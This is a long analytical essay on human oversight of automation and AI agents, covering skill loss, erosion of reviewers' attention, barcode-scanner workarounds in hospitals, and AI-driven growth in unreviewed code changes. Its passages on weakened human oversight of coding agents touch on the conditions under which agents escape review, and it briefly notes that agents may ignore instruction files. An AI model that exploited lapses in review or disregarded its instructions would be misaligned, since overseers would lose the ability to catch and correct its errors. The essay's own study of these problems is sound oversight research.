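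Some evidence suggests that developers do lose their understanding of the code in this way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study in which people supervising coding agents became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and then struggled to find and fix even simple problems.

Two air accidents show how a late or abrupt handover from automation can make recovery harder. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the crew had only seconds to take over after the stall warning. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, the handover came early enough but was abrupt. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and all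 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in flying by hand or in dealing with unreliable speed readings.

In this case, the pilots faced a sudden handover and had hardly practised the skill they needed, and it is difficult to say how much each factor contributed. Either more practice or a clearer display might have been enough for the crew to cope. Two crashes also cannot show how often people take over successfully.

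*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how people perform when they suddenly lose AI help. Participants solved fraction problems either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The assistant disappeared without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

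Part of that difference was probably an artefact, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants could pass this test by copying the assistant's answers. In a second experiment with 585 people, the researchers tested everyone's ability beforehand. The difference shrank, with people who had used AI solving 71% of the problems and people without it solving 77%. This was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. These two groups had done equally well in the test beforehand, but people had chosen how to use the assistant, so another difference between the groups could explain the result.

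A quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget how to subtract fractions. The participants without AI had warmed up by solving a dozen similar problems themselves, and the others may also have come to expect quick answers. A worker whose tool fails in the middle of a shift could likewise still have her skill but be out of practice that day. However, participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by giving up, while a nurse or an engineer would have much more reason to persist. Each problem was also self-contained, so the experiment tested what happens when people lose help, but not when they also lack knowledge of the earlier work. To test both, researchers could give people a half-finished task that contains a fault, and compare those who did the first half themselves with those who received it from an AI agent.

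### Does overseeing agents erode the ability to oversee them?

In August 2026, Mitchell and two colleagues extended Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "Oversight degrades the overseer." Companies and regulators often rely on a person to supervise an agent and step in when it goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argued that supervising an agent makes the person less able to do this.

One argument is that people who supervise an AI agent get less practice at looking for evidence, considering alternatives and working things out, so the skills they need to judge the agent's work decline. Learners may never develop these skills. Without them, people fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Because they seldom have to intervene, they also lose track of what the agent is doing and are poorly prepared when they do have to step in.

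They add that the agent might get worse too, because developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour such plans, which would make the next supervisor even less likely to look closely.

This position paper collects other people's findings, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. The claim that oversight requires skill in the underlying work is fairly well supported. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, for instance, the better programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The experiments on learning Trio and C support the claim that people can learn less when AI does the work, at least over an hour or two. The claim that supervisors become less thorough has some support from the code reviewers whom Yu and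 colleagues followed, but nobody tested whether those reviewers could still review code carefully.

The central claim, that supervising agents for a long time makes people less able to supervise them, is an untested hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop. They cite users' own reports of fading attention, research on older automation, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Weaker connectivity while a tool is helping may mean only that people are making less effort at that moment. Testing the claim would require having supervisors work without AI at the start and again after six months or a year, and comparing them with similar colleagues who had kept doing the work by hand.

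Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she is supposed to authorise, often faster than she can follow them. This is a good reason to expect that adapting will be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, so some of them may already be adapting.

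### When losing a skill does no harm

Most people who use a calculator have become slower at long division, and hardly anyone suffers for it. One could argue that the same will be true of programmers and doctors once their tools are dependable enough, and that preserving skills nobody needs would be sentimental.

The argument is right about some skills. Forgetting how to do long division is harmless for someone who owns a calculator. A broken calculator usually goes blank, so she notices at once, and the sum can almost always wait until she borrows another. If she types an extra zero, she can catch the mistake with a rough estimate, which takes a different and easier skill than long division. Similarly, few programmers can read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and they rarely need to.

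The loss of skill can matter if any of these conditions is missing. An AI tool that writes faulty code still produces output, so the programmer has to find the fault by reading and debugging the code, which are skills she may have stopped practising. A second tool is a poor replacement if it is based on the same model and makes the same mistake. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects cannot wait for another one. In colonoscopy, the doctor's skill matters even while the tool is working, because the doctor steers the camera and the tool can mark only what the camera shows. If doctors inspect the bowel less thoroughly when they use AI, even a dependable tool will not find the growths they pass by.

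Dependability also has to improve faster than skill declines. In an invented example, a tool fails in 1 of every 100 jobs and staff correct 95% of the failures. Over 10,000 jobs, it fails 100 times and 5 of those failures cause harm. A new version fails in only 1 of every 1,000 jobs, but staff are now so out of practice that they correct only 40% of the failures. Over 10,000 jobs, it fails 10 times and 6 of those failures cause harm, so the organisation is slightly less safe even though the tool is ten times more dependable. If staff had kept enough skill to correct 80% of the failures, only 2 would cause harm and the organisation would be safer than before.

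An organisation can use ordinary records to measure how often its tool fails, but it can measure how well its staff recover only when the tool fails or someone switches it off. As the tool improves, it fails less often, so there are fewer unplanned chances to observe recovery. The accounting firm had years of finished accounts, but none of them would have shown that the staff could no longer produce accounts without the tool.

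Not everyone needs to keep the skill. A hospital could let most of its staff forget how to calculate a certain dose by hand if a pharmacist who still knows how is always on duty and can answer in time to treat the patient. The loss becomes dangerous when everyone assumes somebody else still has the skill, or when the last person who has it retires.

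## Local adaptations: how workers fill the gaps around a tool

People who work with a tool every day check its output, take over when it fails, and make local adaptations to it. These adaptations can prevent failures, cause them, or do both. The most detailed evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers watched nurses and anaesthetists get used to new equipment long before any of it contained AI.

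### Gaps and how people bridge them

Cook, Render and Woods (2000), in *Gaps in the continuity of care and progress on patient safety*, conclude that practitioners expect most gaps in a patient's care, and find and bridge them before anyone comes to harm. A gap might be information lost at a change of shift, or treatment that loses momentum when the patient moves to another hospital. They reason that investigators usually find many such gaps after an accident, yet hospitals are full of gaps and few lead to accidents. Bridging them is so much a part of ordinary work that even the practitioners don't recognise it as a separate activity.

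Another possible explanation is that many gaps are harmless even if nobody bridges them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to find gaps that nobody bridged and see what happened to the patients. Cook and colleagues also admit that researchers know little about how practitioners find and bridge the new gaps that appear when a system changes, as it does when a workplace introduces a tool.

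A tool can create a gap by removing something nobody had thought of as part of the work. Patterson, Cook and Render (2002), in *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding*, studied hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. When doctors wrote their orders on paper, a red code on the outside of a patient's chart alerted nurses to urgent orders. Computerised ordering removed the code, and the new software couldn't highlight new orders. One nurse worked around this by guessing what a doctor would order for a patient with chest pain and searching for that order.

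Seven junior doctors estimated that when they used a paper system at another hospital, they reviewed each patient's medication orders about three times a week. With the new bar-code software, all seven said they didn't review orders systematically unless somebody asked a question, because it took too long. Doctors also lost a chance to notice a wrong order, although no job description may ever have listed these reviews as a safety check.

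### Changing the tool or changing the task

In *Adapting to New Technology in the Operating Room*, Cook and Woods (1996) studied the heart-surgery monitor whose "normal" screen somebody had to build before every operation. They followed 22 anaesthetic procedures and found that the extra work tended to come at the busiest moments, a pattern they call clumsy automation.

The anaesthetic teams adapted in two ways. *System tailoring*, as Woods, Dekker and colleagues define it, means changing the device or its surroundings so that people can keep working as before. *Task tailoring* means changing how people work to fit the device. Building the "normal" screen was system tailoring, because it made the monitor show what the team was used to watching. Checking blood pressure at different moments to suit the display would have been task tailoring.

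A designer who inspects the equipment may find system tailoring, such as an altered screen or a taped-on label. Task tailoring exists only in what people do, so the designer would have to watch them work or ask them about it. It may disappear when the people who developed it leave.

### Bar codes at the bedside

Hospitals introduced bar codes to stop patients getting the wrong drug. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and then each packet, and the software compares them with the doctor's orders. It warns the nurse about a mismatch and records each drug as given when the nurse scans it.

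For Patterson and colleagues' study, one researcher watched seven nurses at one hospital for 21 hours before the system arrived, and 26 nurses at three hospitals for 60 hours afterwards. Every nurse typed in at least one patient's number instead of scanning the wristband. Some wristbands wouldn't scan, and some patients had taken theirs off because their arms were swollen. The nurses also believed that typing seven digits was quicker than wheeling a large cart into the room, and most tried not to wake sleeping patients. Several also typed the number for safety, because patients often asked for something when scanned and the nurses wanted to prepare the drugs without distraction so that they could spot wrong orders.

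The software had also made unusual work harder. Doctors sometimes prescribe a dose that shrinks every few days, and they used to describe it in a sentence. A pharmacist estimated that he could check an order written that way in under a minute. After the bar codes came in, the observer watched a pharmacist spend 17 minutes splitting one such order into 14 that nurses could scan.

The new system also put pressure on nurses to be punctual. They had to type an explanation for any drug they gave more than about an hour late, and some worried that managers would compare their times. One nurse thought her colleagues would now postpone other work that shouldn't wait. Before the bar codes were introduced, the observer had recorded a drug round being interrupted because a patient at risk of falling needed restraints fixed.

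The observer saw only one of the three hospitals before the change, which weakens the before-and-after comparison. Some habits at the other two may have been older than the software, but workers could only have started typing a number to avoid scanning after scanning was introduced.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five other hospitals and found 15 types of workaround with 31 types of cause. The table gives five of them.

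| What nurses did | Why | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned a copy of the patient's code on a doorjamb, cart or belt ring | It saved taking the equipment to the bedside | Proof that the person in the bed was the patient on the screen |
| Prepared and carried several patients' drugs together | It saved trips to the supply room | Assurance that each drug went to the right patient |
| Scanned one packet several times for a dose made up of several packets | They assumed the packets were identical | A check on the drug and strength in the other packets |
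| Left the cart in the corridor and took only the scanner inside | The cart was too big or had to stay plugged in | A view of the warning on the cart's screen |
| Muted the alarm | They didn't want to disturb patients | An audible warning |

Most of the causes lay outside the individual nurse. Batteries died, wireless connections dropped and patients chewed their wristbands. Some packets wouldn't scan because somebody had covered the code with a label reminding nurses to scan it. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded, or about 31,800 times. For almost 25,000 of these overrides, they gave scanning failure as the reason without saying what had failed.

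At the same four hospitals, nurses apparently changed what they were about to do after 23,828 mismatch warnings in one year, so working around the scanner meant giving up protection. But neither study measured whether the workarounds harmed patients. Koppel and colleagues inferred which errors were possible from the check each workaround removed. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, still lists network connections, interruptions and a lack of usable codes on drugs and wristbands among the obstacles to using barcodes.

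### What counts as a workaround

*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* defines workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal procedures or workflow". "Temporary" fits a nurse typing in a number because a wristband is soaked, but it fits less well when a nurse carries a ring of bar codes on their belt. Koppel and colleagues suspect that some hospitals had come to treat workarounds as best practice. It makes more sense to define a workaround by whether its purpose is to get the work done, regardless of how long it lasts.

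A workaround is deliberate and an error is unintended, but the two can look the same to an observer. The review *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* reports difficulty classifying cases in which nurses gave a drug without checking the patient's identity band. It counts these as workarounds if the nurse skipped the check because of the time it took. A nurse who forgot the check would have made an error.

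Some rule violations are also workarounds, but not all. A nurse who skips a required check so that he can leave early has broken a rule without working around anything. The harder case is when the rule itself keeps a patient from getting treatment. The nurse who went looking for the chest-pain order found two drugs in the ordering system, but the bar-code software didn't show them because a pharmacist hadn't yet verified them. He borrowed the more urgent one from another patient's drawer and gave it, bypassing a check for allergies and dangerous combinations to protect the patient's heart. This was both a violation and a workaround, and calling it only a violation would leave out his reason.

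It also created a new gap. The software couldn't record a drug it didn't display. When the nurse entered the dose hours later, the software stamped the entry with the later time. A nurse on the next shift who trusted that time might have delayed the next dose.

A workaround can have the same effect as sabotage, although only the saboteur wants the work or the tool to fail. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who was trying to give a patient a drug but couldn't scan its smudged label, so she copied the label from the ordering system and scanned the copy. The scanner was then comparing the order with itself and would have approved whatever was in the packet.

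In drift, a group gradually moves away from a procedure and may come to regard the new practice as normal without ever deciding to adopt it. *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals* reports that some clinicians scanned items after using them, too late for a safety alert to help. Doing this once in an emergency is a workaround, but it becomes drift when the whole unit does it every day and new staff learn it as the normal order, even if each person had a good reason the first time. Managers retrained the staff, but one interviewee said that "after a few months it goes back to how it was".

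### The nurses who made a sepsis tool usable

The first well-documented case involving modern AI concerns sepsis, a deadly but treatable complication of infection that doctors often struggle to recognise early. Duke University's health system began work on a prediction tool in 2016. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, staff had learned to dismiss an earlier system's pop-up alerts because there were so many. The new tool, Sepsis Watch, used a model trained on 50,000 patient records. It sent alerts to the hospital's rapid response nurses, who informed the emergency department doctors.

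This plan left a gap between an alert and a doctor's decision to act on it. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious when a nurse called, and wanted to know why the AI had flagged the patient. In an article that Machine Learning Times reposted, the nurse Dina Sarro recalls, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The calls also upset the usual relationship between the two professions, because nurses were now telling doctors which patients needed attention.

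Elish and Watkins's 2020 report on the project, *Repairing Innovation*, describes how the nurses dealt with this by using what they knew about the doctors' schedules to call when a doctor was likely to listen. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* adds that they sometimes saved up several patients for one call to interrupt the doctors less. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work". The nurses were using the tool as its designers intended, so these were local adaptations rather than workarounds.

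The repair work was emotionally tiring. Nurses who saved up their calls could also delay telling the doctor about the first patient, although early treatment is critical in sepsis. The delay might still have been justified if a doctor who felt pestered would have ignored the call. A hospital could find out by recording when each alert arrived, when the nurse called and when treatment began.

More recent evidence on nurses comes mainly from the press. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, a nurse in Nevada was still listening to the ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman when a sepsis flag led the charge nurse to tell him to put her in a room immediately. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that later evaluations of a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic found it substantially less accurate than marketed. Epic says that studies in clinical settings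 found better outcomes. Nurses in California and New York City have also protested against unregulated algorithms, which suggests that some no longer think it should be their job to make such tools work.

### Developers' private rules

Developers who use coding agents also do a kind of repair work. Many put standing instructions, like those in Allspaw's constructed example, in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. In Cook and Woods's terms, writing this file is system tailoring. A developer who reads every change to the login code line by line but skims changes to the page layout is doing what they call task tailoring.

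An instruction file is less reliable than a relabelled monitor. The monitor shows what the team has set it to show, but a language model may not follow an instruction, particularly if the session is long or another instruction conflicts with it. A developer who must be certain that an agent never touches the live database needs to withhold the password. An instruction only makes the mistake less likely, and after writing one she may stop watching for the mistake.

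Some checking habits are also more useful than others. Rerunning a supplied example is a poor one, since it could not expose the ignored refunds in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. A better habit would be to write a test for any requirement the existing tests don't cover.

The evidence about such rules in real workplaces is weaker than the evidence about bar codes. Salerno and colleagues' survey suggests that setting limits for agents in advance is common, at least among respondents. But an observer might have seen something different, as Patterson's observer did when every nurse bypassed a wristband scan. The survey also doesn't show how many errors the limits prevented.

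### Using AI without approval

Workers sometimes bring in an AI tool their employer hasn't approved. This is also a local adaptation, and it is a workaround if the employer has a rule against it.

Suppose a nurse is discharging a patient who reads only Portuguese, and no interpreter is available until Monday. She pastes the discharge instructions into a public chatbot on her phone and prints the translation. The patient goes home with instructions he can read, but his medical details are now on the servers of a company that has no agreement with the hospital. The nurse doesn't read Portuguese, so she can't tell if the chatbot has turned "every eight hours" into "eight times a day".

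A worker with a belt ring of bar codes can understand how the shortcut works and what it skips, but the nurse knows little about how the chatbot produced the translation, and its developer may change the model at any time. The hospital is even worse off because it doesn't know that she used the chatbot. If another ward discovers that the chatbot confuses dosing instructions, the hospital can't warn her or trace her patients.

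A ban would protect patients' data if staff obeyed it, but it wouldn't provide an interpreter. Koppel and colleagues argue that repeating or adding rules may not reduce workarounds, because many workarounds result from poor design. The same may be true here, although a ban on sending data to outside companies is easier to justify than a rule requiring nurses to wake patients. Approving a secure translation tool would solve the privacy problem and let the hospital keep a record, but somebody who reads Portuguese would still have to check the doses.

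Workers can also use an approved tool in an unapproved way. A company may allow a coding agent on condition that developers approve each action, and a developer may turn on automatic approval because the requests are so frequent. Another company's rules might allow the same setting as standard practice, so it would not be a workaround there. At either company, the danger depends on what the agent can access.

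### Does adaptation create safety or undermine it?

Hollnagel and Woods regard adaptation as one of the main sources of safety. In a passage that Leveson quotes, Hollnagel writes that people can notice when something is about to go wrong and step in before it gets serious. On this view, an organisation that tries to eliminate every departure from procedure will also eliminate the adjustments that keep it safe.

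Leveson replies that people can do this only if the designers have made it possible. They need to be able to detect a hazard and get accurate information in time to act on it. Otherwise, a worker may adapt skilfully to the part of the system she can see but break a safety constraint that is hidden from her. Designers should therefore try to remove hazards first. For instance, if the tubes for oxygen, food and drugs have connectors that don't fit each other, nobody has to be careful to avoid connecting the wrong ones.

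Leveson also argues that people learn poorly from success, because when they skip a step and nothing bad happens, they conclude that it was safe to skip. A simple calculation supports her view. If skipping a step causes harm once in every 10,000 times, a nurse who skips it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing any harm. She would need about 30,000 skips without harm to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, and few nurses will do any one task that often.

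A habit can also become unsafe when conditions change. In a real case that Leveson describes, a nurse had never given a certain drug before one kind of surgery, and no patient had suffered. Then the hospital introduced a new procedure for which patients needed the drug. Nobody told the nurse, the electronic record didn't say whose job it was to give it, and everyone assumed that someone else was doing so. An investigation of the whole system found these causes only after three such incidents. The nurse had not worked around anything, but experience had taught her that leaving out the drug was safe, and she had no way to know that this had changed.

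Resilience researchers can cite the chest-pain case in reply. The constraint was the problem there, because the designers had assumed that a pharmacist would always have time to verify an order first. The nurse could see that this assumption had failed, but the designers couldn't. According to Patterson and colleagues, the next version of the software was due to let nurses record urgent spoken orders before a pharmacist had verified them, which is close to what the nurse had done.

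Leveson could fairly claim this as a success for her own approach, which requires designers to look for false assumptions once a system is in use and correct them. She also doesn't want to remove people, because she considers them necessary for dealing with the unexpected. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's review of his book, Hollnagel does not think conventional safety work holds back progress. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, describes two ways of managing safety, central control and "guided adaptability", and the second term implies that adaptation needs guidance.

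*Safe by design* (Hochstein, 2020) summarises the continuing dispute over how far an organisation should count on adaptation. Leveson considers a system dangerous if it depends on people adapting, because that means the designers haven't done their job. Resilience researchers consider such dependence inevitable. Hochstein agrees with both, which is reasonable because they are strongest on different questions. One person's clean record is weak evidence about a rare danger, as Leveson argues, but somebody still has to treat the patient in the months before the designers correct their assumption.

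How well the worker understands the danger also matters. The nurse with the chest-pain patient knew which check he was skipping and roughly why it existed. A developer who deletes a line forbidding her agent to open a certain folder, because the line keeps interrupting her work, may not know that the security team added it after a leak. Leveson's argument is stronger the less the worker knows about why a rule exists.

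### Telling a useful workaround from a dangerous one

A useful first question about a workaround is whether it still does what the prescribed step was meant to do. Typing in a patient's number can be nearly as safe as scanning the wristband if the nurse reads the number from the wristband, because she still has to look at the patient's wrist. If she reads it from a list on her cart, the software shows the right patient's drugs, but nothing confirms that this patient is the one in the bed. A hospital that counted both as "typed, not scanned" would miss this difference.

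Whether skipping a check is justified also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Borrowing the heart drug can be justified because a patient with chest pain would have had to wait for a pharmacist. Scanning a doorjamb can be hard to defend, since the alternative was usually a walk to the bedside.

Neither comparison gives an error rate. To get one, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, observed nurses giving drugs in Dutch hospitals and recorded both workarounds and errors. The nurses didn't know the real purpose of the observation, so they had less reason to work more carefully than usual. But even a strong association would leave the cause uncertain, because being rushed may make a nurse more likely both to skip the scan and to pick up the wrong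 packet.

Equipment failures offer a way around this. In one month at the four hospitals in Koppel's study, nurses recorded almost 2,000 overrides because of flat batteries, broken scanners and similar faults. A battery doesn't usually die because a patient is very ill or a nurse is careless. If errors were more common when the scanner was broken than when it worked, on the same ward and at equally busy times, the missing scan would be the likely reason. The comparison would need many months of data because serious errors are rare, and somebody would have to check the drugs independently while the scanner was broken.

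A software company could run a similar test on its developers' rules with less risk. It could plant known faults in practice code and have developers review it with and without their usual instruction files and checks. If a rule didn't help them catch any of the faults it was written for, the company could consider removing it after asking why the developer had added it.

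## How spare capacity is used up and adaptation breaks down

Workers need spare time to check an agent's code properly or to walk back to a bedside and read a wristband. Woods thinks they seldom keep the time a tool saves them for long, because organisations find other uses for it.

### The law of stretched systems

Woods's law of stretched systems is that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity", so people exploit any improvement as soon as it arrives. Woods notes that many researchers, including Rasmussen, have observed the same thing.

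Suppose an AI scribe saves a doctor an hour a day. She could use the hour to reread a worrying test result or phone a patient, but her clinic has a waiting list, and an hour is long enough for four more appointments. If the manager adds the appointments, the clinic treats more patients and the doctor is as busy as before. On a day when the scribe fails, she is worse off than before she had it, because she has four extra patients and has to write all the notes herself.

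A tool that does part of the work will raise output even if nobody is any busier, so a rise in output alone doesn't confirm the law. For the law to hold, people must also end up with no more spare capacity than before. Taken literally, the law allows no exceptions. It is more plausible as a tendency, but then the evidence has to show how strong the tendency is.

### A company that asked for twice the output

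In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a business software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged per month, to be reached within twelve months. Merging a change means adding it to the shared copy of the code, normally after a colleague has reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes at this company from January 2024 to April 2026.

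The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply cut the same work into smaller pieces.

It is less certain how much of the rise AI caused. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and against colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 50%. Two stricter methods put the average increase at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

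The extra changes also needed review. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes a month as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of changes per reviewer about doubled. It dealt with this mostly by handing reviews to software.

| Share of all changes | Before the rise | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
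| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate how much the counts changed, because there were about 310 changes in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, people commented on about 65 changes, up from 39, so they did more careful reviewing than before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

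### Results that count against the law

A company whose leaders demand twice the output is not a very fair test of whether organisations will demand more. Even at this company, several results fit the law badly.

Developers did not work much longer. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He et al. attribute at most a fifth of the gain to extra days. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-authored, so output could have doubled without stretching the people who submitted the changes. The researchers did not measure whether developers had any free time left, which is what the law concerns.

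The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the rise. The law suggests that managers would press reviewers to do more of this work, but the company relaxed that demand when it raised the other. Woods could reply that the same reviewers roughly doubled their approvals without comment, as one would expect of people with more to review and no more time.

The timing also differs from the law's "as soon as", because the company demanded more before the tools had delivered it. The announcement was followed by a rise of only about 10%. In collections of code created before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was about 12%, which could have been due to chance. A tool that brings little improvement leaves an organisation little to exploit, so the law may not apply to that part of the company.

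Quality did not suddenly get worse, as far as the company's records show. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and the share that developers managed to merge drifted from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were busier than usual, but not disproportionately busy with repairs. These findings do not contradict the law, which predicts higher demands rather than more failures, but they do count against the six-step sequence's expectation that failures will break through. However, the records cover only faults that somebody found and repaired by changing the code, and the researchers had no data on outages.

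Human review has not declined everywhere. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and this share barely changed after coding agents arrived. The typical rate for changes made with AI was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among those the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Colleagues were therefore already reviewing this group's work less than other people's before these agents were in use.

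Studies also disagree about delays. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' changes merged very slightly faster on average than people's. *On Autopilot?* (2026) suggests one way to reconcile these findings. In the open-source projects it covers, most of the changes that people made with AI were closed without any explicit review, so they may not have had to wait for a reviewer.

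### Work that nobody asked for

Woods attributes stretching to pressure for performance and efficiency, which leads organisations to ask more of their staff. Staff may also stretch themselves. Counts, in a University of California news story, describes research by Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan that *Harvard Business Review* featured in 2026. The researchers spent eight months observing and interviewing employees at a 200-person technology company. Employees who used generative AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without being asked. The tools had made them feel able and willing to do more.

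This study supports the law's conclusion better than the software company study does, because it found people giving up time that a tool might have saved them. It also suggests that pressure from managers is only part of the explanation. If so, a manager cannot protect a team's spare capacity just by leaving its targets unchanged.

But the study covers only one company, and observation and interviews can't show how people would have worked that year without AI. Some may also have enjoyed the wider range of tasks. Neither study includes a team that tried to keep the hours it saved free, so neither can show whether an organisation can avoid the law's effects by choosing to.

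### Why a little more work can mean a lot more waiting

When people have little spare capacity, a small increase in work can cause a large increase in delay. Suppose one reviewer can check an average of 10 changes a day. If changes arrive at random, review times vary randomly and she takes the changes in order, queueing theory gives the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review:

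average time in days = 1 / (10 − arrivals per day)

The denominator is her spare capacity. When 7 changes arrive a day, she could check 3 more, and a change takes a third of a day on average. When arrivals grow by about a third, to 9.5 a day, she could check only half a change more, and the average time grows sixfold, to two days.

Spare capacity also determines how quickly she recovers from a disturbance. If she is ill for a day, that day's changes pile up, and afterwards she can work through them only with the capacity left over after she handles new ones.

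| Arrivals per day | Average time per change | Time to clear the backlog from one lost day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 day |
| 7 | 0.33 days | 2.3 days |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 days |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 days |

At 10 arrivals a day there is no stable average time, and the queue keeps growing. The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took the same time, the average time at 9.5 arrivals would be about one day instead of two, but it would still climb steeply as spare capacity approached zero.

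With 9.5 arrivals, a reviewer who is ill for one day returns to a backlog that will last for nearly three weeks. The problem is harder to see on an ordinary day, when the delay is annoying but bearable. A manager who looked only at how busy the reviewer was would prefer 9.5 arrivals to 7, because she would be working 95% of the time instead of 70%.

Real queues rarely grow forever, because people change what they do. If the reviewer halves the time she spends on each change, she can check 20 a day. With 9.5 arriving a day, the average time falls to about a tenth of a day and the queue almost disappears, but each change gets half as much checking.

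Something similar seems to have happened at the company whose output had doubled. He and colleagues measured how long changes took from first draft to merging, and tracked the threshold above which a change was among the slowest tenth. That threshold rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and fell again in early 2026. For changes that a person had commented on in writing, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because the company put fewer changes through this more careful review.

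### More failures at nearly the same failure rate

The number of faulty changes that get past review depends on how many changes a team makes, what share of them are faulty and what share of the faulty ones reviewers catch. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, 4% are faulty and reviewers catch 75% of those. Reviewers then catch three of the four faulty changes and miss one.

The team then adopts an AI tool and makes 200 changes a week. The tool writes slightly better code, so only 3% are faulty. But the reviewers have twice as much to read and catch only 60% of the faults. On average, they miss 2.4 of the six faults each week.

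The people who deal with failures now get more than twice as many escaped faults, because the number of changes has doubled and the share with an escaped fault has risen from 1% to 1.2%. A manager tracking only that share might reasonably call it flat. But if each fault takes an engineer two days to trace and repair, she used to spend two days of a five-day week on them and now spends 4.8, which leaves almost no time for a fault that is harder than usual.

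To keep escaped faults at one a week, reviewers would have to catch five out of six faults (83%) instead of 60%, while their workload doubled. If they still caught only 60%, the tool would have to reduce the share of faulty changes to 1.25%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a flat revert rate is weaker reassurance than it seems. He et al. estimate that a developer using AI at April 2026 levels submitted 1.8 times as many changes as before and 1.4 times as many reversals, so the revert rate fell while the number of reversals rose. Twice as many useful features may well be worth 40% more reversals, provided the company has also found the time to deal with those reversals.

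### Saturation, brittleness and stretching past the limit

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility describes what happens as spare capacity runs out. It starts from his argument that finite resources and changing conditions will always produce events that nobody planned for. The *risk of saturation* depends on how much capacity a team has left relative to what it will need for current and upcoming problems. If two engineers each have an hour free this afternoon, the one whose company is about to release new software is at greater risk than the one who expects a quiet day.

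*Graceful extensibility* is the ability to stretch beyond one's usual limits when a surprise requires it. After a bus crash, for example, an emergency department might call in off-duty staff, move stable patients elsewhere and postpone minor cases. These new resources and changed priorities let it keep treating patients past its normal limit. A brittle department would do well up to that limit and then collapse. Saturation therefore makes collapse likely but not certain, because a team that can get help in time may avoid it.

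Woods (2019) adds that graceful extensibility trades off with optimality. The reviewer who receives 9.5 changes a day is close to optimal if one counts only the changes she checks. At the lower workload, she could have checked 3 more changes a day, and this spare capacity looks like waste until she is ill or an urgent repair arrives.

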